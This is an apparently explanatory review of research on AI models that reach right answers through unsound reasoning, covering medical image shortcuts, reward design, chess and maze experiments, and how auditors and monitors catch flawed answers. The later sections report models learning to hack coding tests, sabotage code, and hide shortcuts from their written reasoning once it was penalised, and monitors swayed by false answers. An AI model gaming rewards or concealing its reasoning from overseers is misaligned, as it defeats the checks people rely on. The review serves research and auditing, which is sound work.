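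Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of medical questions, replacing the image with a blank one or one from another question. The version trained with an outcome reward on images and text was the most accurate, at 58.8%, but it changed only 39.8% of its answers when given the wrong image, compared with 48.2% for the original model. The version trained on text alone scored 56% on pathology questions with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks reward guessing from the question, but the study did not test the models at a new hospital.

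In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to replace only the lesion with plausible tissue, because replacing the whole image changes everything in it. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Their score is the share of erased images in which the model no longer reports the lesion, minus the same share for the control images. A model scores 0 if it always answers "yes" or if it answers "no" whenever it detects an edit.

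Nine commercial models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported them in 41% to 62% of cases. Some erasures may have left traces of disease, so specialists reviewed a sample of 36 and accepted 20 as successful. In those 20, the models still reported a lesion 43% of the time.

Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and scored 0.76, compared with 0.27 to 0.47 for the commercial models. Unlike the other two studies, this one also tested models on new datasets from other sources. MedScope-4B still rarely reported erased lesions there (8.3%), but it recognised only 47.6% of the real ones, down from 84.9% on the main test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognised 74.1% of the real lesions in the new datasets.

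Better grounding on edited images therefore didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy in MedScope-4B. It also didn't help with unedited images. On pairs of frames from the same patient's colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, MedScope-4B scored 0.24, no better than the model it was built from. A later version that also trained on unedited images scored 0.61 at a hospital it hadn't trained on. A model can evidently learn to respond to missing evidence in one kind of image without learning to find that evidence everywhere.

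### The cues that never broke

Researchers usually look for a cue after a model has failed, so a model that relies on a cue but keeps working at the next hospital may never be investigated or written up. They are also more likely to find cues that people can see, such as a metal token or an arrow, which are easy to show convincingly in a paper. Most of the hospital cues in Zech and colleagues' X-rays were too subtle to show this way, since ordinary-looking regions of an image were enough to identify its source.

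Publishing failures more often than other cases can make flawed evidence look like a much stronger warning than it is. Suppose 100 models rely on such evidence and 20 fail at a new hospital. If researchers publish 15 of the failures and only 5 of the other 80 cases, readers will see a failure rate of 75% when the true rate is 20%. These numbers are invented because the studies include no register of medical models from which to calculate the real ones.

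The broader studies include cases where little went wrong. Ong Ly and colleagues' Stanford model lost only 2 or 3 points at other hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks trained to detect differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays. It found such shortcuts in COVIDx but not in three other datasets that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues examined a type of dataset that was close to the worst possible, so the size of the failure they found is weak evidence about medical models in general.

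According to Biecek and colleagues, neuroscientists use single patients to form ideas about how the brain works and group studies to test whether those ideas hold more widely. The pneumonia, COVID-19 and sepsis cases are like the single patients, in that they suggest that models that reach right answers from wrong evidence may fail at new hospitals. Testing this more widely would require the same kind of follow-up study as for mathematics and agents, in which researchers choose the models before anyone knows how they perform at new hospitals.

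A model could perform well at every hospital where it is tested and still be dangerous. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, and it could still do well on X-rays from other hospitals, because doctors there use chest tubes too. In an emergency department, it might then miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

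## What training on right answers with unsound reasoning does

A network that identifies collapsed lungs by detecting chest tubes gets full credit for each correct label, because training only compares its labels with the true ones. Developers often train language models in a similar way, with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. If these rewards strengthen unsound reasoning, right answers reached through it could help cause later failures as well as predict them.

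### Four answers to one problem

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model answers the same problem several times. Each answer gets an advantage, A, which compares its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts to reduce 16/64 and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The step scores in this table are invented and rate how sound the reasoning is.

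| Working | Outcome reward | Advantage | Step score | Advantage if the step score is added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16 and writes 1/4 | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +1.45 |
| Cancels the 6s and writes 1/4 | 1 | +1 | 0.2 | +0.23 |
| Divides both numbers by 16 but writes 1/5 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.38 |
| Subtracts 16 from 64 and writes 1/48 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.30 |

The outcome reward strengthens the lucky derivation exactly as much as the valid one. It also discourages a small slip as much as nonsense.

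Training can reinforce a lucky answer even more strongly on a hard problem. If cancelling the 6s had produced the only right answer of the four, its advantage would be 1.73. If all four answers were right, every advantage would be zero, so training on this problem would not correct the lucky one.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the same problem as an average over many answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly with probability α and always gets the right answer when it does. Its unsound reasoning gives the right answer with probability ε. The average reward is then:

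α + ε(1 − α)

With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the average reward is 0.64. If the model's guesses improve until ε is 0.3, the average reward rises to 0.72, even though the model reasons soundly no more often.

The same formula shows why an outcome reward can still improve reasoning. As long as ε is low, sound reasoning gets more reward on average. Cancelling digits gives the right answer for 16/64 but not for 26/64. Ye and colleagues' results fit this. Claude, as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning, but in only 8% after training with an outcome reward. The two samples may contain different problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results show no sign that the reward made flawed reasoning more common.

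### Using step scores as a filter

One possible remedy is to add a score for the steps to the reward, as in the last column of the table, but this can lower accuracy. Ye and colleagues tried it with a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each step. The model in training learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score. Its accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for the outcome reward alone.

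The paper's own method, PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which answers to train on. It keeps right answers with high-scoring steps and wrong answers with low-scoring steps. In the fraction example, it would keep the first and last rows and discard the other two, so training would not reward cancelling the 6s.

PROF raised average accuracy to 51.7% and lowered the share of flawed right answers from 8% to 6%. But on a small Llama model, this version of PROF scored 22.7%, slightly below the outcome reward's 23.6%. A version that used step scores only for the right answers reached 25.4%.

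The step scores were a fairly weak guide to flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, but discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

Ye and colleagues also took problems that both trained models had solved and generated eight new endings from each step of the solutions. Endings that began from PROF's steps reached the right answer more often, by 9% to 37% depending on the benchmark. This is some evidence that PROF's successes were more repeatable, but PROF's model was also more accurate overall, and the problems didn't change.

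### Rewarding solutions with a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues reported a much larger effect. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric worth ten points for each training problem and score a set of sample solutions, then trained a small model to reproduce Gemini's scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems using the small model's scores as the reward, and trained a second copy with an outcome reward for comparison.

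With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the rubric-trained model reached at least one right answer through reasoning judged sound on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the outcome-trained model. Miracle steps, where the right result appears without a derivation, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

The evaluation is not independent of the reward, because Gemini also graded the final solutions. A model trained on Gemini's standards could learn to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. The count of miracle steps also excluded every solution that Gemini gave full marks under its own rubric, so it could not include flaws that the rubric missed.

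As a partial check, human annotators judged the reasoning flawed in 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 right answers (37.7%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33.5%). That difference is small enough to be chance. The rubric-trained model produced more right answers with sound reasoning, 304 against 251 from the same number of attempts, but mostly because it got more answers right.

The annotators' labels give no sign that Gemini favoured the model trained on its rubrics. Among the answers Gemini approved, the annotators rejected 1 of 253 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 218 from the outcome-trained one.

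The headline result looks so much larger partly because a problem counts as solved if just one of 1,024 attempts is sound, so a modest improvement in each attempt can turn many failures into successes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about 11 of them. With so many attempts, the judge, Gemini, also has many chances to approve a flawed answer. It approved about 3% of the answers that the annotators considered flawed. If its mistakes were independent, it would have a 95% chance of approving at least one of 100 flawed answers to the same problem.

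The rubrics may also help because they contain a stronger model's knowledge of how to solve each problem, which the outcome-trained model never received. This benefit would have little to do with soundness, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

One kind of flaw, errors that didn't affect the answer, rose from 67 to 118 under the rubric reward. The researchers attribute the increase to longer and more detailed working. An example comes from the reflection problem, in which the outcome-trained model undid two rounds instead of six. The rubric-trained model found the right answer by showing that any two rounds return a point to its starting position, but then miscalculated a coordinate in an unnecessary final check.

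An auditor who counts any error would mark both solutions as flawed, but the rubric-trained model's derivation would also work for five rounds, and the other method would fail. Mang and colleagues didn't test whether this advantage holds on changed versions of their problems.

### Chess analysis that a program can check

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided using a language model as the judge during training. They chose chess because Stockfish, a strong chess program, can check much of the reasoning.

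Verifiable process supervision (VPS) uses reinforcement learning to reward chess models for good moves and for claims that agree with the chess engine Stockfish or the rules. Before this step, the models were trained on 10,000 examples of analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the analysis states what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win.

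| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Final move is the one rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
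| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

The outcome reward more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis much worse. VPS reached about the same accuracy with far better analysis. Some of the difference in analysis comes from missing claims, because Kim and colleagues counted an error of 100 points whenever a model didn't state a chance of winning. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average error under the outcome reward was the full 100 points, which suggests that the model had largely stopped stating usable figures. An auditor should treat missing evidence differently from wrong evidence.

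VPS could be expected to improve the claims it rewarded, so a better test is whether the models used those claims. Kim and colleagues altered the stated chances of winning so that the candidate moves ranked differently. The final move changed in 93.6% of positions for the VPS model, but in only 41.5% for the model trained with the outcome reward. Process supervision had evidently brought the stated evidence closer to the evidence the model used.

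VPS didn't make the model more robust to changed prompts. When the researchers removed the reminders about chess from the prompt, the VPS model's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.2%, and when they let it reason in any format, it fell to 49.4%. The outcome-reward model's accuracy fell from 51.8% to 50.4% and 47.7% under the same changes. The VPS model therefore lost slightly more (2.0 and 4.8 points, against 1.4 and 4.1), although Kim and colleagues write that it consistently lost less. It was still more accurate than the outcome-reward model with all three prompts.

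Those changes affected the instructions, not the chess, so they provide little evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar kinds of position. On grade-school mathematics, too, sounder steps barely improved accuracy. A small model got about 76% of the problems right with either reward, although 90.5% of its arithmetic steps were correct with VPS and 65.8% with the outcome reward.

### Working from a different maze

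Some experiments suggest that a model can learn well from reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of the search, and a correct path. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. Because A\* has exact rules, software can check every step of a trace.

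The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of a different maze. They did this for mazes without loops and for grids with randomly placed walls, and tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar types of maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Accuracy with correct traces | Accuracy with shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops, same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
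| No loops | No loops, with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | No loops | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on paths alone, with no traces, solved only 10.0% of the familiar mazes without loops. Writing a trace therefore helped a great deal, even when the trace described another maze. The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace with a right answer. They still usually did better on new mazes than the models trained on sound traces, although an auditor who read their traces would count every success as flawed and expect them to do worse.

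This is direct evidence against ranking models by flaws in their working, at least in this setting. But accuracy still depended on the mixture of traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell below the level for fully correct traces, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

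The models also received further training with an outcome reward. The model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes improved in accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% on that type, while the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Its accuracy also rose from 40.8% to 63.7% on mazes without loops, which were unfamiliar to it. So it became more robust even though right answers with invalid traces became much more common. The model trained on mazes without loops kept nearly all of its traces valid on that type, so outcome rewards don't always make valid traces less common.

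Invalid traces became more common on harder mazes. In a separate test, a model solved 67.8% of mazes within its training range of difficulty, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. On the hardest mazes, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces. A rise in the share of correct solutions with invalid traces could therefore be a sign that a model is facing unfamiliar problems, even if the invalid steps don't cause its failures.

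The evidence that traces need not be meaningful is weaker for pretrained models, which have already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained one such model, Qwen3-8B, on the mazes. They describe the results as largely consistent with the others, but the model did worse with shuffled traces than with correct ones on all five test sets, scoring 76.6% against 99.3% on one of them. However, *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering study in which pretrained models did better after training on incorrect traces with correct answers than after training on correct traces.

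In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment on whether models can learn to recover from flawed working in mathematics. They inserted an error into the first step of some training solutions and rewarded Qwen3-4B only if it still reached the right answer. On 100 new problems with a flawed first step, the resulting model got 24 right, compared with 19 for a model trained without such errors. Both got 41 right on problems without the errors. The five-problem gap is within sampling error, so it is only a hint that training on flawed steps can teach recovery.

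### What written reasoning can reveal

The models trained on shuffled traces wrote down searches that didn't fit the maze, so they must have found their paths by some other computation. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating such text as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it. They argue that people shouldn't use it to decide whether to trust an answer. In one of their studies, showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

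This is a good reason to distrust written reasoning by default, but not to dismiss all of it. The VPS chess model usually changed its move when the researchers changed its analysis, so a flaw in that analysis would be evidence about how it chose the move. In the maze models, an invalid step is little evidence of how the model found the path. An auditor needs evidence that a model's answers depend on its written reasoning before treating flaws in that reasoning as a warning.

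Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for an agent's tool calls, because these have effects outside the model. If an agent deletes the wrong file, it doesn't matter whether its explanation reflects its internal computation. But there is still the related question of whether rewarding agents for particular successes changes how they behave later.

### Correct code and reasoning about cheating

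Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Removing such programs from the training data may not be enough to prevent this.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), three users of the online forum LessWrong (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout) tested this. They prompted a model to hack coding tests and discarded the solutions that hacked the tests. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions. The trained model became more likely to hack, even on tasks from the same source as its training data.

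*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* attributes this to the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. Its analysis found that 50% of these reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% identified one of the tests as wrong. When an honest program comes with reasoning that focuses on the tests, training rewards both.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Most of the traces weren't especially suspicious. When one of the researchers read ten at random, seven looked innocent. The prompt may also have left subtler patterns in the text that a reader wouldn't notice. The training set had only 146 examples, and although the researchers checked many by hand, they could have missed a few hacks. Even so, the experiment comes closer than most to testing whether training on right answers with bad reasoning causes later misconduct, because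 it measures the model's behaviour after that training.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks where those methods earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

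One remedy was to tell the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The effect of training on a flawed success therefore also depends on what the model is told. In the LessWrong experiment, before training the model, the researchers removed a prompt that encouraged hacking. This may have taught the model to approach tasks that way without being asked. In Anthropic's experiment, the permission stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn to cheat without learning to ignore its instructions.

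### Training that removes the warning

Developers can also train a model directly on the kind of case where it misbehaves, but a better score afterwards may be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test built from fictional dilemmas. The models' scores improved on that test but not on separate audits.

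Training on material less similar to the test worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. These results fit the idea that a model can learn the right response to a familiar test without learning the reason for it.

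Penalising bad reasoning carries a different risk, because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving the bad reasoning out of what it writes instead of reasoning better. Process rewards could have the same effect, because they are also based on what the model writes. Kim and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing whether the chess model's moves depended on its analysis.

Google described a case of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who checked only the written reasoning, though it didn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives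 this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

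## How to audit right answers before release, and what an audit can miss

In an audit, a developer inspects the evidence behind a sample of a system's right answers before releasing the system. The developer should read the model's reasoning and also change the evidence to see which answers change. Reading alone can miss shortcuts, because training can teach a model to leave them out of what it writes, as Google's accidental penalty seems to have done.

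### Six steps

Suppose a company has built an app that tells people with poor sight what is in a tin. The app does well on the company's test photographs, and the company wants to know whether that will last. It could proceed as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. List the changes to expect in use. Brands will redesign their tins, and people will take photographs in poor light.
2. Draw a random sample of right answers, say 300. Choosing answers that look suspicious would turn up more flaws, but it wouldn't show how common they are.
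3. Check the grounding of each answer. The auditor covers the product's name and any picture of the food, then asks again. If the app still says "tomato soup", it didn't need the proper evidence.
4. Group the flawed answers by cue. Of 30 flawed answers, 24 might follow the colour of the tin and 6 the brand's logo.
5. Alter each cue, leave the proper evidence alone and retest. The auditor recolours the tins without touching the name or picture, and also runs the original photographs again.
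6. Decide whether to release the app, fix it first or restrict its use.

Before the retest, the auditor knows only that 24 of 300 right answers (8%) seem to depend on colour. That is a suspicion, because the app might read the name perfectly well whenever the colour is unfamiliar. Suppose the app gets 90% of these answers right again on the original photographs but only 40% on the recoloured ones, while the soundly based answers fall from 95% to 93%. The sound answers act as a control, since an edited photograph can be harder to read for reasons that have nothing to do with the cue. The extra loss for the flawed answers, calculated as for the mathematics problems, is 48 points, and the auditor can estimate what the cue will cost:

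risk = share of right answers that use the cue × extra loss × share of inputs on which the cue will change

If a quarter of tins get a new colour, the app would lose about 1% of its right answers (0.08 × 0.48 × 0.25). The audit measures the first two factors, but the third is a forecast, so a wrong list of expected changes would make the result wrong. The 40% is also rough. With only 24 answers in the group, it could easily be off by 20 points, so it would be worth collecting more photographs for any cue that looks important.

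This works for changes the auditor can make one at a time, but no set of edits will reproduce a move to a new hospital.

### Equal flaws, unequal losses

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give good evidence that a count of flaws can't replace the retest. They trained small language models on artificial school mathematics problems, for which software can check every step of the working. One model learned from correct working, one from partly shuffled working, and one from working that belonged to other problems. The training problems had up to 15 operations.

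| Working used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

Neither of the last two models wrote a valid solution, so counting flaws couldn't distinguish them. But one of them, trained on shuffled working, did as well on longer problems as the model trained on correct working, while the other's score fell almost to the 15% it could have gotten by always answering zero.

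The auditor could have spotted the weaker model without reading any of its working, by breaking down its ordinary accuracy by problem length. Its 81.7% average came mostly from short problems, and it was already failing on the longest familiar ones.

When the model trained on correct working got the longest problems right, its working was invalid 31.6% of the time. In more than half of these invalid solutions, the grammar and arithmetic were correct and the only error was a step that used the wrong quantities, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have passed them.

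### Explanation methods and unknown cues

An auditor has to find a cue before altering it. Several methods are meant to show what an image classifier relies on. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the auditor names, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

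Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three on models they had trained to rely on a planted cue. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the images were photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and checked that the prediction switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

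Feature attribution and concept activation could confirm a visible cue, such as the tag, if the researchers already knew to test for it. They were much worse at revealing the blur. When the researchers looked only at images without the cue, as an auditor who doesn't know about it might, none of the methods conclusively showed that the model was defective. Feature attribution also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

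They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. People who hadn't been warned about possible cues gave the defective model a median of 4 with no explanation and 3 with an explanation from any of the three methods, so the explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. Training-point ranking also lowered the median for the sound model from 4 to 3, so it didn't help people tell the two models apart. Among people who had been warned, only those using concept activation rejected the defective model, with a median of 2.

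*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, concluding that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Both papers predate current models. For now, it seems safer to use these methods to confirm a cue the auditor already suspects than to search for new ones.

### Confidence that comes too early

A model that takes a shortcut may settle on its answer before doing most of its reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, published in September, turned this idea into a detector. They interrupt a model after each step of its reasoning, make it answer at once, and record the probability pᵢ of each possible first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Confidence at that point is:

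confidence = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The highest value is 0, when one token has all the probability. Two equally likely tokens give −0.69. The detector then measures the area under the confidence curve over the whole solution, so a model with high confidence from the start gets a high score.

To label shortcuts, the researchers gave models a hint that revealed the right answer, then removed the hint. A right answer counted as a shortcut if the model failed without the hint. The detector is given only the run with the hint, so its task is to predict failure after a cue disappears, which is what an audit needs. With hints, its AUC was between 0.78 and 0.94 in mathematics and between 0.64 and 0.77 on questions about code. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector took less than half a second per question, compared with about four seconds for a rival method that samples many answers after each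 step.

This is promising, but the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the mathematics test used only hard questions. On an easy question, a model may be sure from the start because it knows the answer, so the detector could raise many more false alarms in ordinary use. The researchers also needed labelled examples to set the alarm threshold, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue has none.

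*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) examined the confidence that models express in words. GPT-4o judged 15,282 solutions from 15 models. It found that confidence matched the strength of the reasoning in only 3.4% of lucky guesses on text questions and 7.6% on questions with images, compared with 95.9% and 94.7% of sound solutions.

That would be an excellent detector if the two labels were independent, but the same judge assigned both after seeing the right answer. A judge that labels the reasoning wrong will nearly always label a confident tone unjustified, so the two labels are close to being the same judgement. A fairer test would use separate judges, neither of them shown the right answer or the other's verdict.

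### Monitors that know the answer

A second model, called a monitor, can also read the reasoning and flag mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling the monitor the right answer helps. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models. Using physicists' labels and a debate between language models, they classified 130 solutions as right and sound, 83 as wrong and 24 as right but containing an error.

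Eight monitors then read the solutions. When the final answer was wrong, knowing the correct answer raised their recall, the share of flawed solutions they flagged, by about 30 percentage points. This is expected, since a monitor could compare it with the solution's answer without reading the argument. When the final answer was right, knowing the correct answer lowered average recall from 0.521 to 0.438.

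The fall may be due to chance, since there were only 24 such solutions and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.196 to a gain of 0.030. In 22 of them the error was also fairly harmless, for example because the model corrected it later. One of the other two solutions was for a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge would make a resonance frequency rise or fall. The model answered that it would fall because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency happens to fall as well. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often monitors catch flaws like this one.

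When monitors knew the answer, they also wrongly flagged fewer sound solutions, 24.3% on average compared with 34.5% without it. This nearly offset their lower recall. On right answers alone, the average of recall and the share of sound solutions left unflagged was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it, where guessing gives 0.5. The choice of monitor mattered more. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 4% of sound solutions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 92%.

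A second experiment gives much stronger evidence that monitors rely on the answer. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 wrong solutions and told seven monitors that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The rate at which the monitors flagged solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously found the exact faulty step without an answer. When given the false answer, the monitors passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

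This could happen by accident, because 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely had faulty official answers. An auditor of right answers also gains little by showing the monitor the official answers, since every solution in the sample will match them. It is better to hide them, and to try the same swap on a few solutions to see how much the monitor depends on the official answer.

### From flags to a rate

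Even a useful detector can produce mostly false alarms when few right answers are flawed. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 right answers, 100 of them flawed. The monitor has a recall of 0.438, and we assume it wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. It would then flag about 44 flawed answers and 90 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
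| Total | 134 | 866 | 1,000 |

Only a third of the 134 flags are correct, and more than half of the flawed answers go unflagged. At the monitors' actual false-alarm rate of 24.3%, there would be about 263 flags, and only one in six would be correct.

The share of answers flagged (13.4%) is therefore a bad estimate of the share that are flawed (10%), but the auditor can correct it. Write f for the share flagged, s for recall, φ for the false-alarm rate and p for the true share of flawed answers. Flags come from both groups, so:

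f = ps + (1 − p)φ

Rearranging gives:

p = (f − φ) / (s − φ)

In the example, p = (0.134 − 0.10) / (0.438 − 0.10), or about 10%. But this corrected figure is sensitive to errors in φ. With the same number of flags, p would be about 4% if the true false-alarm rate were 12%, and 15% if it were 8%. Even if the auditor knows both error rates exactly, chance variation in a sample of 1,000 answers leaves a 95% interval from about 4% to 16%. With a false-alarm rate of 24.3%, the interval would run from zero to about 24%.

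Auditors who also read some of the unflagged answers don't have to assume either error rate. Suppose experts read all 134 flagged answers and find 44 flawed, then read a random 200 of the other 866 and find 13 flawed. At that rate, about 56 of the 866 are flawed, which brings the total to about 100.

Finding nothing is informative too, though it doesn't prove that there are no flaws. If a share p of right answers is flawed, the chance of finding none in 300 random checks is:

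(1 − p)^300

The chance of finding no flawed answers falls to 5% when their true share, p, is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is below roughly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this limit. Even if every flawed answer became wrong, the system would lose at most about one in 100 of its right answers from this cause, provided that new inputs don't lead it to use the cue more often.

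The calculation assumes that a checker never misses a flaw. If the checker had a recall of 0.438 and raised no false alarms, finding no flaws in 300 checks would only put the share below about 2.3%. People also miss flaws and disagree about them. In the physics study, the physicists and the debating models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time.

### Testing close variants

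A developer could skip the inspection and test the model directly on changed questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues built 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They asked 18 models each question six times and calculated how often a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each question in a family four times.

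The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to be right. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on the stricter measure. Much of the drop comes from requiring every attempt to be right, since a model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right 85% of the time. But the models' failures cluster on particular questions. Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time on single tries, which would give 59% for all 16 if its errors were independent, but it scored 85.8%.

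Failures don't cluster much within families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed all 16 attempts in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if success on each question were independent of success on the others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the models failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. Right answers on three versions can therefore be a poor guide to the fourth, so a developer needs to test the specific change that users will meet.

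Good variants take a lot of work to make. Kelly and colleagues started this stage with 251 families that people had found easy enough, then discarded 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong official answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. A developer who skipped this check could easily mistake flaws in the questions for failures of the model.

Variant tests also detect failures without identifying their causes. In one study, a language model sorted the wrong answers by type of error and classified 73% as errors in perceiving the image. It classified 8% as cases where the tested model had answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, which looks more like reliance on a cue. The researchers didn't label the reasoning behind right answers, so their results can't show whether right answers reached by flawed reasoning would have predicted the failures.

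A variant test must compare answers with the truth, not just with each other. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce outputs, such as examples of a concept, and then judge whether those outputs were valid. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation among ten models, but it is a good reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign that a model's answers are well grounded.

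### Measuring the model's internals

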